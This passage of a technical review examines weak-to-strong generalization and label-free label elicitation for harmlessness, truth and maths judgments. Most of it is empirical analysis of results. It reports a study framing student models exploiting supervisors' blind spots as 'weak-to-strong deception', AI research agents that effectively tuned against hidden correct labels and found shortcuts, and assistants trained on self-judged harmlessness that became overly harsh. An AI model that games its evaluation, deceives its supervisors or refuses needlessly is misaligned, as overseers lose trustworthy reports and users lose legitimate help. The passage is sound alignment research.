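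$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big).$$

$\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when two predictions agree. The student's prediction is $f(x)$, the weak label is $f_w(x)$, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 for the largest students, so most of their training signal eventually comes from their own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

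This loss relies on the right concept being salient to the student, because it helps only if the student's confident judgments are better than its supervisor's. It improved results on most of the language datasets. It would presumably make results worse wherever the student is confident about the wrong concept. The label-free methods picked up a wrong concept when they sorted political claims by leaning.

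### Making a task more salient

Burns and colleagues also tested the largest models on the language tasks without fine-tuning. On many of seven datasets, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. Smaller models did poorly with such prompts. The largest models therefore had little left to learn, and weak labels mostly had to indicate which task to do.

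In a second experiment, the researchers returned to the final layer, where a linear probe trained on correct labels had reached 72%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones. The probe now reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap, so training on partly wrong labels had made the correct concept easier to extract.

In a third experiment, they tried to increase salience without labels by fine-tuning the base models to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations. This text included both good and bad replies, with no indication of which ones people preferred. The fine-tuning raised the PGR in reward modelling by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training.

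The salience of a task partly depends on how much relevant text a model has read. Newer base models have often seen assistant transcripts in pre-training, so judgments about an assistant's replies may be more salient in them than in the models that Burns and colleagues tested, for reasons that have little to do with a general concept of harm.

### Harmlessness and toxicity in small models

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) applied the same design to two safety tasks. In the first, GPT-2 small taught GPT-2 medium to recognize unsafe prompts. In the second, models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 series learned to continue a text without producing toxic language. These are base models with at most a few hundred million parameters.

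| Task | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at recognizing unsafe prompts | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Average toxicity of continuations (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

For toxicity, the paper reports a PGR of 0.373, but this is the share of the gap that remained, (0.222 − 0.200) / (0.259 − 0.200). The paper's formula gives a PGR of 0.63.

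The difference between 0.18 and 0.63 doesn't show that toxicity is more salient than safety. The toxicity task measures how the model writes, so a student can do well by imitating mild text without learning to recognize toxic text. The performance gap on this task is also only 0.059, which makes the PGR unreliable.

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used larger students, including the base models OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B. The task was to pick the more harmless of two replies. Each supervisor was trained on 4,000 pairs and then labeled another 4,000 for the students. The students outperformed their supervisors in most cases, so weak labels elicit some judgment of harmlessness from base models.

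The researchers then added a competing goal. In one version, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled helpfulness pairs, which made it misjudge some harmlessness pairs it had judged correctly before. They measured the share of these new mistakes that fell on pairs where a strong model trained on correct labels was confident but a weak one was not. In the reward modelling experiments, this share was around 20% or more, and sometimes above 50% when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. It grew as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

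Yang and colleagues call this "weak-to-strong deception" and suggest that strong models may detect gaps in their supervisors' knowledge. A simpler explanation, which requires no intent to deceive, is that the supervisor's labels are least informative on exactly these pairs, so they do little to counter the other goal. Either way, the result counts against the salience hypothesis. If harmlessness were salient enough, the student should have relied on its own concept of it where the labels gave little guidance.

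Other studies of harmlessness also use small models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same kind of data with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tests the Pythia base models on harmlessness and helpfulness, but not on a task skill.

Safety traits also differ in whether a student model can surpass its weaker teacher. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), a Pythia model with 14 million parameters taught one with 410 million. The student was more robust than its teacher to unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. It became fairer than its teacher only when training explicitly penalized unfairness in both models, and it never surpassed its teacher in protecting private data.

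### Preferences, maths and code with the same student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared chat preferences with two skills, judging maths solutions and judging programs. The student was the base model Qwen3-4B, supervised by a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Most of these methods scored around 0.2 across the three tasks, so preferences had no clear advantage over skills.

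The researchers then had a team of AI agents look for better methods. The best one reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. Its PGR was 0.94 on maths but only 0.47 on code, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

These scores overstate what weak labels can do. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn the PGR each time, so the correct labels still guided their choice of method. The high scores show that the base model could learn to make these judgments, but someone with only weak labels wouldn't have known which method to trust. The agents also found shortcuts on the skill tasks. In maths, for example, the most common answer to a question was often correct.

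One of the agents' methods also failed to transfer to a larger model. On a set of helpfulness preferences for Claude Sonnet 4, it improved accuracy by 0.5 points, within the noise. When the researchers asked the base model to choose between two replies with a single token, its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect a better prompt, such as one that lets the model reason first, would have elicited more.

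All of these tasks ask the model to judge an answer. Writing one seems harder to elicit. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), DeepSeek models learned to solve GSM8K maths problems from a weaker model's solutions. With written reasoning, the supervisor solved 74.8% of the problems and the student 75.2%, against a ceiling of 80.4%, so the student recovered only 7% of the gap (a PGR of 0.07). Without written reasoning, the student did slightly worse than its supervisor. Comparing recognizing harm with solving maths problems would therefore make harm look more salient than it is, so both tasks in the comparison should be judgment tasks.

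### Why weak labels need pre-training

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical account of how pre-training helps. In their simplified model, the inputs vary in every direction, but vary more along one direction $v$, which represents the main concept that pre-training has picked out:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; I + \lambda v v^\top).$$

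The researchers' intended concept is another direction, $v_*$. Two quantities describe how much pre-training helps: $\lambda$, the prominence of the main concept, and $\rho = |v^\top v_*|$, how closely the main concept matches the intended one.

They prove that a student starting from random weights learns essentially nothing about a difficult concept, even with correct labels and a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions. A student that starts close enough to $v_*$ can learn from weak labels. If $w$ is the student's current direction and $L_{\text{weak}}$ is its loss on the weak labels, then

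$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \;\ge\; \mu \lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \phi \lVert w - v_* \rVert,$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward $v_*$, and $\phi$ limits how far the supervisor's errors can distort that pull. The right-hand side is positive as long as the distance to $v_*$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$. Training on weak labels therefore moves the student closer to the intended concept until it is about $\phi/\mu$ away, and then progress can stall. If the supervisor is further away than that, the student overtakes it.

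The account also explains why prominence alone isn't enough. If $\lambda$ is large but $\rho$ is small, pre-training has made the wrong concept prominent, which gives the student no useful start. Something like this probably happened in the label-free experiments that found stated opinions and political leanings instead of truth.

To test the idea on real models, Yao and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments on hundreds of checkpoints from the pre-training of Pythia and OLMo models, using preferences about harmlessness and helpfulness. Later checkpoints outperformed their supervisors, but early ones didn't. Success correlated with how linearly the model represented concepts, although longer pre-training could have caused both. The experiments didn't test a task skill such as arithmetic, so they can't show whether harmlessness becomes easy to elicit earlier than task skills do.

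### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues removed the weak supervisor and had the base model label its own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. For a dataset $D$ of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, they define the **mutual predictability** as

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big).$$

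Each term uses the probability that the model assigns to the label $y_i$ when all the other labelled examples are in the prompt. These probabilities are high if the labels follow a concept that the model recognizes.

Labelling everything "True" would also make each label easy to predict. To rule this out, the method counts **logical inconsistencies**, $I(D)$. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is also better than A. The full score is

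$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying is more harmless than honesty or the reverse, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code or the reverse. Consistency requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them mix the concepts, for example by rating both honesty and cheating as more harmless, so their labels don't predict each other well. The other two are coherent, but one of them labels every claim incorrectly. The model's understanding of the word "harmless" makes the intended labelling more probable than the reversed one, whereas contrast-consistent search can't choose between them.

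With thousands of examples, nobody can check every labelling, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the current labels, and fixes any new contradictions.
3. It keeps the change if the score $U$ rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

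Steps 2 and 3 repeat and can revise earlier labels. The method is fairly robust to bad initial labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when all of them were wrong.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why such methods can work. The more probable a set of labels is under the pretrained model, the shorter the message needed to describe it to someone who has the model. Choosing coherent labels therefore means choosing a concept that is simple in the model's terms, which is close to a formal definition of salience. It also follows that these methods succeed only if the pretrained model approximates well whatever produced the correct labels.

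### Accuracy on maths, truth and preferences

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models. The tasks were to judge solutions to GSM8K maths problems, using the 8-billion-parameter model, and to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions and choose the "more helpful and harmless" of two replies from the Alpaca dataset, using the 70-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracies after fine-tuning, except in the columns for no examples and for the label-free probe CCS.

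| Task | No examples | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label per pair) |

On both GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within 1.1 points of the accuracy achieved with golden labels. Relative to accuracy without examples, it recovered 96% of the performance gap on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA. By this measure, truth is no more salient than correctness in maths.

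CCS gives a different order. It did best on maths and worst on Alpaca, and it closed about 63% of the gap on maths but only 9% on TruthfulQA. The order of the tasks therefore depends on the method, as the toy example in the first section suggests. The choice of models also complicates any ranking, because the maths model was much smaller. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ICM fell moderately short of golden labels on TruthfulQA too.

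ICM also worked on a task unrelated to safety or ordinary skills. The model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for golden labels and an estimated 60% for human judges. A base model can therefore apply concepts other than safety ones without labels.

To test whether the model simply tolerates wrong labels, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the golden labels until they were as accurate as ICM's labels. The random errors did more damage than ICM's errors, presumably because ICM's errors fit the model's own understanding of the task.

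### The poem test

In the poem test, ICM failed to discover a preference for poems containing the word "sun". Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model.

Labels based on the word "sun" should be easy to predict from one another, because a capable model shown a hundred such examples could probably work out the rule. This labelling may therefore have had a high score. ICM's search apparently never found it, because the search starts from a few random labels and then relies on the model's existing idea of a better poem. ICM elicits the model's existing interpretation of the question, which may not be the one the researchers want.

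No model could guess an arbitrary personal taste from the instruction alone, so the test doesn't compare safety with skills. A base model asked which reply is more harmless can at least use the meaning of "harmless". But developers' policies on harm also contain arbitrary choices, such as how much medical detail to allow, and label-free training would have the same trouble with these.

### An assistant trained without human labels

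The result that most directly favours safety over skills comes from a larger experiment. Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM with the base model of Claude Sonnet 4 to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on high-quality human labels.

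A reward model based on Claude Opus 4 then scored both assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

We would expect this pattern if safety were more salient than skills. But each score is relative to the human-supervised assistant, so it also depends on how good the human labels were. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels are better for maths and code, where people can check an answer, than for chat and safety. If they are right, the base model could compare well with the human labels on safety even if it understands safety no better than maths.

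Their tests of the reward models support this explanation for maths. On two difficult test sets, one of them about maths, most reward models scored close to chance, but the Claude Sonnet 4 model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels evidently contained information about these questions that ICM did not elicit from the same base model.

The safety score also depends on the judge. An assistant can look safer by refusing or warning more often, and the Opus reward model may score such replies higher. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an earlier project, trained assistants on a model's own judgments of harmlessness. These assistants were more harmless than those trained on human feedback, but with too much training they became overly harsh or added stock phrases to most of their replies. A higher safety score therefore does not necessarily mean better judgment about harm.

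### How much random labels achieve

In a January 2026 forum post, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which parts of ICM matter. They tried much simpler methods on the same datasets and base models. One was to put a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt.

On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On maths, accuracy stopped improving at about 61% with four randomly labelled examples, but reached about 68% with 16 correctly labelled ones.

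The maths result gives a useful example of how to read a PGR. Without any examples, the model was about 10 points less accurate than with random labels, so its accuracy was about 51%. Using this as the baseline,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{61 - 51}{68 - 51} = \frac{10}{17} \approx 59\%.$$

Random labels contain no information about which solutions are correct, so the model must have gained those 10 points from the rest of the prompt, for instance from the example questions and the "True" or "False" answer format. A method could therefore recover more than half of the gap without learning anything from its labels. The choice of labels could affect only the last 7 points on maths, and less than one point on Alpaca.

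Across the datasets, random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap. Fine-tuning on labels produced this way recovered 62% to 96%. Bootstrapping, which reuses the model's own answers as labelled examples, did better. With a check for logical consistency, it recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompts and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning, without optimizing mutual predictability.

One random label was enough to elicit a preference for helpful and harmless replies, possibly because the model applies this preference as soon as it recognizes the format. This result doesn't establish that the preference is more salient than correctness in maths, because a few correct labels may be a poor guide to what the model could eventually learn about the preference.

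### Larger datasets, a leak and trouble with replication

Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by increasing the training sets for maths and Alpaca from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples. Training on golden labels now gave roughly 10 points more accuracy. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. The researchers think the larger sets teach the model something new instead of eliciting what it had already learned.

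This affects what "matching golden labels" means. Adding 10 points to the ceiling Wen and colleagues reported for maths would lower ICM's PGR from 96% to about 72%. That figure is rough because the two studies used different prompts and Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM on the larger sets. The gain on Alpaca also shows that people's preferences contain regularities that one example in a prompt doesn't elicit.

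The TruthfulQA result has a different problem, which is that correct labels leaked into ICM, a method that is supposed to use none. ICM's consistency check required answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label if their *correct* labels matched. For example, "London", "Rome" and "Moscow" are all wrong answers to the question of which is the largest European city that doesn't host its national government. If the model labels "London" as wrong, the check forces it to label the other two as wrong, even if its predictions for them are uncertain.

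So among the three main tasks, only the truthfulness task has the leak. The leak can't explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency check made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. But it makes the 90.9% hard to compare with the maths result, where the check relied only on whether two solutions gave the same answer.

Using the original code and settings, Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM's results on two datasets. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Someone without correct labels couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they couldn't stop the search there.

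The original study may also have measured starting accuracies that were too low because its prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 75% without any examples, compared with about 65% in the original study. Many correct examples raised it to about 78%, a gain of about 3 points instead of the original 15. The researchers aren't sure that the prompt is the reason for the difference.

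### From Alpaca to harmlessness

Alpaca is the only one of these datasets that includes harmlessness, and it combines it with helpfulness in a single label. Suppose harmlessness decides a share $s$ of the pairs. The accuracy is then

$$A = (1-s)\,A_{\text{helpful}} + s\,A_{\text{harmless}}.$$

If harmlessness decides 5% of the labels ($s$ = 5%), a model that guesses on those labels scores only 2 points lower than one that gets 90% of them right. Wen and colleagues don't report $s$. The example they print compares two replies to a request for a sudoku puzzle, where harm plays no part.

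Noise in the reference labels makes differences harder to see. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$m = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,(1-a) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

With a quarter of the labels wrong, true accuracies of 90% and 70% are measured as 70% and 60%. This halves the gap, so a method can score within a few points of the reference even if it is much worse. The PGR doesn't change on average, because the noise shrinks its numerator and denominator by the same factor, but it becomes less reliable.

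Noise in the *training* labels can instead lower the reference itself. Alpaca's human training labels came from one person per pair, while the test labels were the majority view of four. ICM beat human labels by 68.0% to 65.5%, and part of that advantage may have come from avoiding individual annotators' mistakes. Such an advantage is useful if the alternative is a single annotator, but it is weak evidence of how salient the concept is.

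Combining the two traits also hides what happens when they conflict. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be more helpful but less harmless than a refusal, and the instruction to choose the "more helpful and harmless" reply doesn't specify which trait takes priority. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, adding correct helpfulness labels made base models worse at judging harmlessness. A base model that labels its own data could likewise favour helpfulness in these cases, with little change in its accuracy on Alpaca.
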